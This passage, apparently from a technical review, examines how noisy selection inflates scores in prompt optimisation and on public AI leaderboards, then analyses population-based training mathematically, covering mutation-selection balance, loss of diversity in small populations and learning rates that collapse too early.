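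In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Much of the improvement still carried over to held-out questions. On a question-classification task, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and by 24.2 with 256. But on grade-school mathematics, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

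Reusing the questions also meant that once a lucky instruction was in place, later rewrites had to beat its inflated score. With 16 questions, the measured gains of those later rewrites were exaggerated by 5.2 points, while a model with fresh questions would predict 9.7. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, but they did not isolate its cause. In the one setting where they tried drawing new questions every generation, the final gain did not improve.

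The problem also affects GEPA, which evolves a pool of candidate instructions for language models and returns the one with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions on a banking task, the gain was 18.8 points on the validation set but 1.2 points on held-out questions. Hu and Tang recommend estimating real progress with questions that play no part in selection. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 such questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

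### Choosing winners on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards also pick winners from noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse by re-ranking models on repeated random samples of a benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score and place 13 models in a leading group that the benchmark cannot reliably separate.

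During 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private would not remove this inflation. Adding tasks reduces it, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

The curse grows if a developer can test several variants and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of another, which scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose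 models compete on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of choosing the best variant, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that luck gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It still promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*,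 it added that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

That objection is right about luck, because new votes bring new noise. But a real difference in votes is an improvement only if voters' preferences match what users need. If they don't, more votes will only make the wrong winner's lead more certain.

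Singh and colleagues offer some evidence of such a mismatch. They trained models on different mixtures of data. A mixture with 70% Arena data raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that the same training would raise a model's score with human voters.

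## Population-based training written as a selection and mutation equation

When the score is fixed and has a peak, copying without mutation keeps narrowing a population. Population-based training (PBT) also perturbs the hyperparameters of each copy, which widens the population. Borghi and colleagues turn a simplified version of PBT into an equation that contains both effects. In one limit, the equation becomes the replicator equation with one extra term, and for a quadratic score it gives the width at which the population stops narrowing.

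### The simplified algorithm

Each of N networks has weights θ and hyperparameters h. The weights follow gradient descent on a loss L(θ, h), with noise that represents the random choice of training data at each step. Which networks are copied depends on a separate fitness F(θ, h), such as accuracy on held-out data.

Every τ units of time, each network is replaced with probability τ, so each is replaced once per unit of time on average. The replacement is a copy of network j with probability proportional to exp(F_j), where F_j is j's score. A network that scores 1.0 is therefore e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely to be copied as one that scores 0.6. The copy keeps its parent's weights, and each of its hyperparameters shifts by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ.

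Under this rule even the best network can be replaced, whereas the truncation rule of Jaderberg and colleagues replaces only the bottom fifth. Borghi and colleagues also describe a variant that removes networks with probability proportional to exp(−F). When score differences are small, this variant makes selection twice as strong, because good networks gain as much from being removed less often as from being copied more often.

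### The limit of many networks

When N is very large, a density p(θ, h, t) can stand in for the list of networks. It changes according to

∂p/∂t = T[p] + M[e^F p / ∫e^F p] − p.

T[p] is the effect of training, which changes weights but not hyperparameters. The fraction is the distribution of the parents. M spreads out the parents' hyperparameters by mutation, and −p accounts for the networks that the copies replace.

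Borghi and colleagues prove that, over any fixed time interval, the random population converges to the solution of this equation as N grows and τ shrinks. This convergence is similar to convergence in the weak topology.

The theorem requires F and its slope to be bounded. The score −x² meets both conditions on a bounded region but neither on the whole line, because it falls without limit and gets steeper as it falls. A developer could also count every score below −100 as −100, which caps the slope at 20 and changes nothing for networks within 10 of the optimum. The theorem also assumes a limit on the slope of the loss, which would rule out a quadratic loss, but the proof actually needs a limit on how fast that slope changes, and a quadratic loss has one.

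The general bound behind the proof shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of networks and D counts weights and hyperparameters together. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many networks for a toy problem with D = 4, and far too many to train for a real network. The theorem therefore justifies the equation as a limit for large N, but doesn't guarantee that it describes a population of 32.

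### Effective fitness

Training usually takes many more steps than copying. Borghi and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the weights settle into a fixed distribution before the next replacement. For the simplest kind of training noise, this is the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−βL(θ, h)), where β is large when the noise is weak. Since h alone determines this distribution, only the hyperparameters still evolve. Their *effective fitness* is

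F̄(h) = ln[average of exp(F(θ, h)) over the settled weights].

Effective fitness can exceed the average score when results vary. Suppose one learning rate always yields a score of 1, while another yields 0 or 1.9 with equal probability. The second has a lower average, 0.95, but its effective fitness is 1.35. Networks are copied after their scores are known, so a setting with variable results benefits from its lucky runs. This advantage disappears when selection is weak. If all scores are a tenth as large, the steady learning rate has an effective fitness of 0.1 and the variable one 0.0995.

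Borghi and colleagues' first test problem has an effective fitness that one can work out in full. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), as in the toy problem of Jaderberg and colleagues, but training pulls both weights toward a target h₀ instead of toward 0. A second hyperparameter, h₁, sets the strength of the training noise. If the chance of being copied is proportional to exp(αF), where α is the *selection pressure*, the effective fitness is a constant minus

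ln(1 + αh₁²/2) + 2αh₀²/(1 + αh₁²/2).

For any given noise strength h₁, this is a quadratic in h₀ that peaks at 0, and it gets flatter as the noise increases. With α = 100, the curvature is −200 without noise, −67 at h₁ = 0.2 and −3.9 at h₁ = 1. So a score that is quadratic in the weights can also be quadratic in a hyperparameter, with a curvature that depends on how noisy training is.

As the noise vanishes, F̄(h) approaches the score of the network that minimises the loss for that h. PBT then approximates bilevel optimisation, which means choosing the hyperparameters whose fully trained network scores best. The proof assumes a single best set of weights for each h, although Borghi and colleagues expect that weaker assumptions would be enough.

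### What the averaging leaves out

If weights always settle before the next copying event, it makes no difference which weights a copy inherits, so the averaged equation describes a population in which only the settings are heritable. In practice, copying weights provides much of PBT's benefit.

It also has one fixed best setting, whereas the best learning rate often changes during training. Jaderberg and colleagues compared full PBT with runs that used PBT's final hyperparameters from start to finish. Full PBT did better on navigation and other 3D tasks, which they took as evidence that it works well because it adapts the settings over time. In the translation runs, the learning rate started small, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then fell roughly exponentially.

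Mutation alone could cause part of such a fall. Raising a learning rate by a factor of 1.2 and then lowering it by a factor of 0.8 multiplies it by 0.96 overall, so a line of networks perturbed 100 times without selection would typically end with 13% of its original learning rate. But learning rates also fell when Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators with factors of 2.0 and 0.5, which cancel, so selection must have contributed there. Borghi and colleagues' mutation adds a random amount with mean zero, so it has no such bias on whatever scale the developer uses for the trait.

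### The replicator equation plus diffusion

The last step makes each replacement gentle. Let every score difference be multiplied by a small number ν, and let each mutation have variance νσ². A setting with effective fitness F̄(h) then supplies copies in proportion to 1 + ν(F̄(h) − average), since exp(z) is close to 1 + z when z is small. Mutation smooths the density a little, which adds νσ²/2 times its second derivative. Measuring time in units of 1/ν replacements gives, for a single hyperparameter x with fitness f,

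∂p/∂t = p(f(x) − f̄) + (σ²/2) ∂²p/∂x².

The first term is the replicator equation, and the second is diffusion, the same term that describes heat spreading along a rod. Borghi and colleagues derive this limit formally but do not prove convergence.

Mutation also means the population is no longer limited to the trait values it started with. Normally distributed mutations immediately put some density at every trait value, so an infinite population can reach the best value even if it was missing at the start. A small population can reach that value only if a few mutations are enough to produce it.

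### Where mutation and selection balance

For a fixed quadratic score and a normal population, selection changes the variance at the rate 2aV², and diffusion adds σ² per unit of time:

dV/dt = 2aV² + σ².

If a is negative, the two terms cancel when

V = σ/√(2|a|).

With a = −1 and σ = 0.1, the variance settles at 0.071, a standard deviation of 0.27. A population that starts with variance 1 has variance 0.34 at t = 1 and 0.078 at t = 10, and its variance stops changing visibly at about t = 30. Without mutation, the variance would keep falling as 1/t.

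The networks end up in a single cluster around x*. Whether this counts as a monoculture by trait depends on the tolerance, because about 94% of the networks lie within 0.5 of the optimum but only 29% lie within 0.1. The average score stays 0.071 below the best possible score, however long the run lasts.

Pathiraja and Wacker describe the settled variance as the geometric mean of the mutation variance σ² and 1/(2|a|), the variance that selection alone would leave after one unit of time if the population started out very wide. The settled variance is therefore proportional to σ, so cutting σ to a quarter cuts the population's variance to a quarter but only halves its standard deviation.

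With several traits, the balance between selection and mutation differs by direction. In a direction where the score is flat, selection does not oppose mutation, so the variance grows by σ² per unit of time without limit. In the chatbot example, selection on formality removed 81% of the variance in answer length, which the test did not score. Mutating answer length with σ = 0.1 would eventually restore that variance.

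### Keeping up with a moving optimum

A settled cloud keeps its ability to adapt. Its mean approaches a fixed optimum exponentially at the rate σ√(2|a|), which is 0.14 per unit of time in the example. If the optimum jumps by 0.9, the mean comes within 0.1 of it in about 15.5 units of time, and recovering from a second jump of the same size takes no longer.

If the optimum moves at a steady speed v, the mean follows with a constant lag of v/(σ√(2|a|)), which is 0.071 at v = 0.01. Without mutation, the lag keeps growing.

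Larger mutations shorten the population's lag behind the moving optimum but increase its spread, and both lag and spread lower the average score. For a = −1 and v = 0.01, σ = 0.05 gives the best compromise, with an average loss of 0.055, compared with 0.076 at σ = 0.1 and 0.14 at σ = 0.02. A PBT run whose best learning rate keeps changing therefore needs some diversity, and the right amount depends on how fast that rate changes.

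### A lower, flatter peak can win

Mutation also affects which of two peaks takes over. A cloud on a peak of height H and curvature a has an average score of H − σ√(|a|/2), so a sharper peak lowers the average more. With σ = 0.1, the average score is −0.71 on a peak of height 0 and curvature −100, and −0.37 on a peak of height −0.3 and curvature −1. The lower peak therefore takes over, although the higher one would under selection alone. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Pathiraja and Wacker derive it from exact solutions.

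Developers may welcome this effect because mutation penalises a setting in proportion to its fragility, meaning how much its performance depends on one precise value.

### Strong selection in separate rounds

The diffusion equation assumes gentle selection, but Borghi and colleagues' experiments use α = 100 and replace every network at each update. In that case it is better to follow the variance from round to round. Let k = α|a|. Selection changes V to V/(1 + 2kV), and mutation then adds σ²:

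V → V/(1 + 2kV) + σ².

For k = 100 and σ = 0.1, the variance settles at 0.0137, a standard deviation of 0.12. The diffusion formula gives 0.0071, which is impossible because each round of mutation adds 0.01 to the variance. With k = 1, the two formulas nearly agree, giving 0.076 and 0.071.

The population approaches its resting state quickly. Selection brings any starting variance below 1/(2k), so with k = 100 the variance is at most 0.015 after one round of selection and mutation. Once the variance has settled, each round divides the mean's distance from the optimum by 3.7. Replacing models gradually rather than all at once does not change the resting state, because a population that stays the same under a full round of selection and mutation also stays the same under gradual replacement.

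Borghi and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that does not require a quadratic score. If the effective fitness has a unique maximiser and selection is strong enough, the population mean comes within any chosen tolerance of that maximiser, at an exponential rate. The selection pressure required depends on the tolerance, the starting population and the length of the run, so the theorem does not determine where a population with a given α ends up. It also does not cover the population's spread, so a population whose mean is at the optimum could still contain very different networks.

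A quadratic score meets the theorem's conditions if we correct an apparent misprint. As printed, one condition requires the score to fall at least in proportion to the distance from its peak, which is impossible near a smooth peak. The proof allows the score to fall at least in proportion to a power of that distance, and for a quadratic the power is two.

Another condition requires the effective fitness to keep falling, far from the peak, at least as fast as the square of the distance grows. The many-network theorem requires a bounded F, which makes the effective fitness bounded, so no score on an unbounded space can meet the conditions of both theorems. A bounded range of hyperparameters, which most developers set anyway, would remove the conflict, but the proofs do not cover that case.

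### Truncation selection does not fade

The usual PBT rule ranks networks and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Selection therefore does not weaken as the population narrows, as it would if networks were copied in proportion to exp(F).

Suppose a normal population has its mean at the optimum and only the nearest half survives. The survivors lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, and the variance formula for a normal distribution with both tails cut off gives them 14% of the original variance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the same formula to models trained repeatedly on their own output. If the next generation is again normal, each round leaves 14% of the remaining variance, so 0.3% is left after three rounds. If the survivors are simply duplicated, the variance still falls geometrically but more slowly, because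 their distribution becomes nearly uniform and each later round leaves about a quarter of the remaining variance.

PBT's own rule is milder. It replaces the worst fifth of the population with copies of the best fifth, which leaves 35% of the variance after the first round, before mutation adds any back.

Curvature matters much less under this rule. Multiplying every score by 100 makes a peak 100 times as sharp but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the half nearest the peak survives and mutation roughly restores the bell shape, the variance settles near σ²/0.86, or 0.012 for σ = 0.1, whatever the size of a. Only the sign of a still matters, because it determines whether the best networks are in the middle or at the extremes.

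Fast narrowing is harmful when the population starts far from the optimum. On a straight slope, each round of keeping the better half moves the mean up by 0.80 standard deviations and leaves 36% of the variance. Over all rounds, the mean travels only about two of the original standard deviations before the variance is gone. Selection in proportion to exp(F) would not narrow the population on a straight slope, because it has no curvature.

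*SN-EDA* (2026) addresses this premature convergence in algorithms that fit a normal distribution to the survivors and draw the next generation from it. One remedy multiplies the fitted variance by a factor between 1 and 10. The factor rises by a quarter after each improvement and otherwise drops by a fifth, since a large constant factor would slow convergence near the optimum. In PBT, mutation has to prevent premature convergence.

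Once the true differences between scores are much smaller than the random errors in measuring them, truncation still replaces networks but hardly favours the better settings.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, changed the rule partly for this reason. They trained populations of eight language models by reinforcement learning, with small and therefore noisy validation sets, and found that replacing weights too often reduces diversity. Under their rule, only a model in the bottom quarter can change. If it trails the best model by more than one threshold, it keeps its weights and mutates its hyperparameters. If it trails by more than a second, larger threshold, it copies the weights of a randomly chosen strong model, mixes that model's hyperparameters with its own, and mutates the result.

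These thresholds make copying depend once more on the size of the score gaps. If the score is −x², the best model is at the optimum and the replacement threshold is 0.01, copying stops once every model is within 0.1 of the optimum. Several lines of descent can then survive, whereas strict truncation would keep eliminating them. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, the populations outperformed eight independent runs with the same computing budget. That comparison tests the whole method, so it does not show how much the thresholds contributed.

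Borghi and colleagues note that one could formally derive a similar equation for selection by rank, but they leave a rigorous convergence analysis to future work. Their theorems therefore do not cover selection by rank, which PBT uses most often.

### The quadratic experiment

In the quadratic test problem, weights and hyperparameters started uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and copying took place every 50 training steps. With 100 networks, the median score jumped toward the optimum at each copying event and then declined until the next one. It declined because mutation gave the copies slightly wrong targets, and training then pulled their weights toward those targets while the training loss improved.

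Among populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the larger ones had smoother distributions of hyperparameters, as the many-network theorem implies. Both hyperparameters ended up approximately normally distributed around zero, as expected from the balance of mutation and selection.

Borghi and colleagues also varied the amount of training between copying events and compared the results with an algorithm that draws weights directly from the settled distribution. The match improved as training increased from 20 to 50 to 100 steps because, at the step size used, weights cover about 33% of the distance to their target in 20 steps, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. After four copying events, the differences were less evident.

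### Four equal peaks, one population

The second problem uses the Himmelblau function, a standard test for optimisation methods. Its negative,

−(θ₀² + θ₁ − 11)² − (θ₀ + θ₁² − 7)²,

has four peaks with the same height of zero. As before, h₀ displaces the target of training and h₁ sets the noise. Borghi and colleagues ran 100,000 networks, and the population gathered around the peak at (3, 2).

The starting weights favoured the peak at (3, 2). They all lay in the square from −0.5 to 0.5, and plain gradient ascent on the true score reaches (3, 2) from roughly four fifths of that square and (−2.81, 3.13) from nearly all the rest.

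Mutation also makes the peaks unequal. When h₀ is slightly off, training settles at a point displaced from the peak, where the score is about −4h₀² times the peak's squared distance from the origin. Mutations therefore lower the score least at (3, 2), the peak closest to the origin.

| Peak | Average loss from one mutation of h₀ (σ = 0.1) | Share of weights if training reached equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
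| (3, 2) | 0.52 | 34% |
| (3.58, −1.85) | 0.65 | 28% |
| (−2.81, 3.13) | 0.71 | 22% |
| (−3.78, −3.28) | 1.00 | 16% |

If we ignore training noise, then with α = 100 the networks at (3, 2) would produce about 12% more copies per round than those at the next best peak, which compounds to a ninefold advantage after 20 rounds. This is survival of the flattest, and it breaks the tie as Gorban's argument about fragile ties would suggest. The experiment does not separate this advantage from the effect of the starting square, but a run that began with equal numbers of networks near all four peaks would separate them.

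The last column of the table shows a limit of the averaged equation. For h₀ = 0 and weak noise, the Gibbs distribution spreads the weights over all four peaks. If training reached equilibrium between copying events, the population would be nearly uniform in its hyperparameters and diverse in its weights. The simulation ended at one peak because gradient descent rarely crosses between peaks. Even the easiest pass out of (3, 2) is 13 points below the peak, and at h₁ = 1 the density there is e^−27 times the density at the peak. Copies therefore stay at their parents' peak, and the descendants of one peak can take over the population. Large networks also have many separate good solutions, so inherited weights can affect a copy for much longer than the averaged equation allows.

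### Balancing a pole

The third experiment used 500 small neural networks that learned CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Here Borghi and colleagues used truncation selection and let three hyperparameters evolve: the learning rate, the speed at which random exploration declines, and the number of stored experiences per training step.

A network cannot draw its weights from equilibrium in this task, so its fitness was the average reward over its last few episodes. Averaging over more episodes made the scores steadier and learning faster. Borghi and colleagues say this supports effective fitness. But averaging reduces noise under any theory of selection, and a plain average differs from the logarithm of an average exponential, so the result does not distinguish their account from a simpler one.

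After 30 copying events, the high-scoring settings had concentrated in one region of the search space, and larger mutations left the population more dispersed. Both results are consistent with the population forming a single cloud whose width depends on mutation. The experiment did not measure the curvature of the score, so it cannot test the formula for that width.

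## Small populations and the measured loss of diversity in training

In the equations Borghi and colleagues derive for PBT, copying increases the share of a type of network with above-average effective fitness. But in a real population of 32, that type may have only one member, and the program may happen to overwrite it before copying it.

Under their copying rule, a network that scores 0.4 above the other 31 is about 1.5 times as likely as any other to supply each copy. If there is no mutation and its descendants keep this advantage, the replicator equation predicts that they will take over. But a standard formula from population genetics puts the probability of takeover at only (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N), where r is the ratio of 1.5 and N is the number of networks. For N = 32, that is 33%. In the other two thirds of runs, the better type dies out, usually while it has only a few members. If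 it starts with eight members instead of one, its chance of taking over rises to 96%.

Smaller advantages hardly change a network's chance of taking over. In a population of 32, a single network that scores 0.01 above the rest takes over with probability 3.6%, compared with 3.1% for a network with no advantage. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when the gap in scores is below 1/N, where N is the number of networks. With a score of −x² and N = 32, chance outweighs selection for every trait value within about 0.18 of the peak.

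### When chance drops out of the equation

The Moran process is a simple model of copying in a finite population of N individuals. At each step, one randomly chosen individual copies the trait of another, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. Fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. Almi, Durastanti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces*, work out how this process behaves as N grows and w shrinks.

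One replacement changes a type's share by at most 1/N. Selection makes the average change about w/N, while chance gives the change a variance of about 1/N². Both add up over replacements, so selection has a visible effect after about N/w replacements and chance after about N². With N = 10,000 and w = 0.01, selection takes about a million replacements and chance about 100 million. The product wN, which is 100 here, determines which effect appears first.

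| As N grows, wN | Limit |
|---|---|
| grows without bound | The replicator equation |
| approaches a positive constant | The replicator equation plus a random term |
| approaches zero | The random term alone |

If w stays fixed while N grows, the limit is also deterministic, but the speed of change at any moment is divided by the population's mean fitness.

The random term is called the Fleming–Viot operator. For two types with shares s and 1 − s, it makes s fluctuate with a variance per unit of time proportional to s(1 − s). The fluctuations are largest at an even split and stop only when one type holds the whole population. A type can therefore die out in finite time, which never happens under the replicator equation. Because two identical populations can now develop differently, the limit describes a probability distribution over populations instead of a single density.

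Almi and colleagues allow any continuous payoff on a compact set of traits, including a quadratic payoff on a bounded range. Borghi and colleagues let N go to infinity before weakening selection, so wN is infinite throughout their derivation and the random term never appears.

### How soon 32 networks share an ancestor

The Moran process replaces one individual at a time in proportion to fitness, whereas PBT usually ranks the networks. We can still calculate the effect of chance under truncation selection. Suppose a program replaces the bottom eight of 32 networks with copies drawn at random from the top eight, and the ranks are random.

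After one round, each of the eight copies shares a parent with its original, which makes eight pairs. The copies also form 28 pairs among themselves, each with a one in eight chance of sharing a parent, which adds 3.5 pairs on average. The 32 networks form 496 pairs in all, so a random pair shares a parent in a given round with probability 11.5/496, or 2.3%. Two random networks therefore last shared an ancestor about 43 rounds ago on average.

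The whole population takes about 84 rounds to descend from a single founder. Lines of descent merge quickly while there are many pairs that could merge, but the last two take about 43 rounds. Four runs out of five take between about 40 and 145 rounds in total. After 200 rounds, the probability of a monoculture by descent, in which all 32 networks share one founder, is about 97%, even if the scores contain no information.

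Real differences in quality usually speed up the loss of diversity. If one founder's descendants always outranked every other network, their number would roughly double each round until they filled the top eight, and would then grow by eight per round. They would take over the population in about six rounds.

The program copies all of a network's weights together, so variation in traits that the score doesn't measure disappears too. If copies inherit such a trait unchanged, its variance falls by 2.3% per round on average. Half is gone after 30 rounds and 90% after 98. In the earlier chatbot example, selection on formality left 19% of the variance in answer length. That 19% would last forever in an infinite population, but at the rate above it would halve every 30 rounds. The surviving length would depend on which founder happened to win, so two runs with the same test could end with quite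 different answer lengths.

In a small population, chance also removes diversity faster than the replicator equation predicts near a peak, where narrowing is slow. In the worked example with a = −1, an infinite population needs about 194 units of time before 95% of it lies within 0.1 of the optimum. Under Borghi and colleagues' gradual copying rule, 32 networks all descend from a single ancestor after about 31 units through chance alone. Without mutation, a small population therefore becomes a monoculture by trait sooner than the equation predicts, but its one remaining trait value may not be the optimum.

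### How far copies grow apart

Common descent makes networks behave alike only if copies stay similar as they continue training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier, copied it partway through, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They trained both networks to the end with the same randomness, then looked for a barrier, meaning a rise in training loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier indicates that the networks have settled on different solutions.

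At the start of training, changing a single weight could produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only a change about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the neurons of one network to match the other, since two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order. This did not lower the barriers, so they concluded that the networks had probably learned different functions.

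By this standard, most pairs of networks in a PBT population separate late. If ranks are due to chance, two networks at the end of a 200-round run last shared an ancestor about 43 rounds earlier on average, after nearly four fifths of training. Copies made that late would probably remain variations on one solution.

Copies in PBT may separate more than they did in this experiment, because they usually train with different hyperparameters and different random data. In reinforcement learning, where a network (called an agent) learns from rewards for its actions, each agent's behaviour also determines what data it sees next. Kwok and colleagues did not test that setting. They found that networks with no barrier between them still had somewhat different internal representations, and that longer pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive to small changes.

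*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) provides indirect evidence that exact copies can be too similar. The method trains eight networks and restarts when progress stalls. At a restart, half the networks get new random weights. The others keep their old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size with noise added. In tests on four tasks, restarting from exact copies reduced performance substantially, as did discarding all the old weights. The new random weights also add new founders to the population, which ordinary PBT never does.

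### Family trees and population size in the first experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues drew complete family trees for two of their PBT runs, one with image generators and one with agents playing Atari games. In each run, every final network descended from a single initial network. They attributed this to PBT's greedy copying.

Descent from a single ancestor is weak evidence that the winning founder was better. The image-generator population had 45 networks and about 200 opportunities to copy. If networks had been assigned to the top and bottom fifths at random, the chance of ending with one ancestor would still have been about 80%. Jaderberg and colleagues also saw some large family branches survive for a long time before dying out, and concluded that PBT had explored several promising solutions. Random copying also produces long-lived branches, because the last two lines of descent typically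 coexist for about half the time it takes to reach a single ancestor.

Their Atari experiments varied the population size. The table compares the best agent's score under PBT and under random search, which trains the same number of networks with random hyperparameters and never copies any.

| Networks | Amidar, random search | Amidar, PBT | Ms. Pac-Man, random search | Ms. Pac-Man, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
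| 10 | 1,742 | 1,511 | 5,635 | 5,509 |
| 20 | 1,645 | 2,454 | 5,280 | 5,714 |
| 40 | 1,947 | 2,752 | 6,177 | 8,124 |
| 80 | 2,055 | 3,018 | 6,506 | 9,001 |

With ten networks, PBT did slightly worse than random search on both games, but slightly better on the other two tested, Gravitar and Enduro. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that a population of ten or fewer can get stuck because it has too little diversity, and that 20 to 40 networks are enough for consistent gains.

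A larger population is also more likely to contain one exceptionally good network. Random search benefits from this too, but its Amidar score rose by only 18% between 10 and 80 networks, while PBT's doubled. Diversity is a plausible reason for the difference. Another is that a larger PBT population tries more hyperparameter changes. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

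### Learning rates that fall too early

PBT can also favour the wrong networks without losing any founders. Lowering a network's learning rate often improves its score immediately, even when a higher rate would lead to a better network in the end. Because PBT selects on the current score, it favours networks whose learning rate has just fallen. This is a displaced optimum, since the best learning rate for the next ranking is lower than the best one for the whole run.

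Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, ran PBT with 50 networks on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. They ranked the networks every 2,400 training steps and recorded the sequence of learning rates behind the best one. A new network trained from scratch with that sequence averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Because the new network inherited no weights, the 4.9-point gap comes from the learning rates and not from a loss of diversity among the networks. Mutation did not push the learning rates down, since its four multipliers (0.5, 0.8, 1.25 and 2) cancel out on average.

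Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. It selects networks in one group for current accuracy, as in ordinary PBT, and networks in the other groups for how quickly they would improve with the next group's settings. To estimate this improvement, it copies a candidate's weights into a separate "evaluator" network, trains the evaluator with those settings, and records its learning curve. It then compares curves over stretches where accuracy is similar and gives higher fitness to candidates that improve faster. When an evaluator clearly outperforms the best network in the next group, that network copies the evaluator's weights.

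In FIRE PBT, a network's line of descent passes through the settings of each group in turn, which can keep the learning rate high for longer. With 50 networks, the schedules it found reached 76.5% accuracy, about the same as a hand-tuned schedule. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

### A billion steps with simulated robots

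The most detailed comparison of PBT's short-term and long-term results is in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* by Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), who trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated robots in the physics simulator Brax. After every million steps, the program replaced the bottom eight agents with copies of agents from the top eight and multiplied each copy's learning rate and exploration setting by 0.8 or 1.25. The calculation of common descent above uses the same proportions, replacing the bottom quarter with copies from the top quarter.

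They compared PBT with random search (RS) and with a new method, MF-PBT, which applies selection to different parts of the population at different intervals. The table gives the best agent's reward, averaged over the middle half of results from seven runs with different random seeds.

| Task | RS, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | RS, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
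|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search on three tasks at 50 million steps, but at a billion steps it was behind on four and only slightly ahead on Hopper. On Walker2D, PBT gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its reward. The best of PBT's 32 agents ended below a single agent trained with default settings, which scored 4,261.

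MF-PBT had the highest reward in every comparison, although its lead at 50 million steps was often small. Doulazmi and colleagues deliberately tuned two hyperparameters that are prone to falling too early, so the experiment shows how badly PBT can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails.

PB2, a variant of PBT that chooses new hyperparameters with a statistical model instead of random mutation, also fell behind random search in the long run. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five variants in *To be greedy, or not to be* and found that those using such models tended to be greedier. This helped when short-term gains led to long-term ones and hurt when they did not. In theory, too, the model-based variants approach the performance of the greedy schedule rather than that of the best schedule.

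### Testing copying without changing hyperparameters

Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways frequent selection can make PBT fail. In *hyperparameter collapse*, settings such as the learning rate fall too early, and agents that might have found a better solution with a higher rate lose to agents refining the current one. In one Humanoid run, reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. The task has poor solutions that are hard to leave, such as running on one leg, because an agent that tries another gait earns much less at first. In *diversity collapse*, repeated copying fills the population with similar agents, so it contains no alternative to the current solution.

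To separate the effect of copying weights from that of changing hyperparameters, the researchers gave every agent the same fixed default hyperparameters but still let selection copy weights between agents. For comparison, they trained 32 agents with the same settings and no copying.

Copying helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where PBT outperformed the independent agents. Training depends heavily on luck, and copying lets the whole population benefit from one agent's lucky discovery. But PBT could also fall behind the independent agents, even though its hyperparameters could not collapse. Doulazmi and colleagues take this as evidence of diversity collapse. MF-PBT improved performance significantly in this setting too.

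The test also changes the interpretation of the most striking result in the table, PBT's poor performance on Walker2D. Copying weights helped there when the hyperparameters were fixed, but PBT's performance dropped once they could evolve. The poor result therefore mainly reflects hyperparameter collapse, and citing it as a measurement of lost diversity would be misleading.

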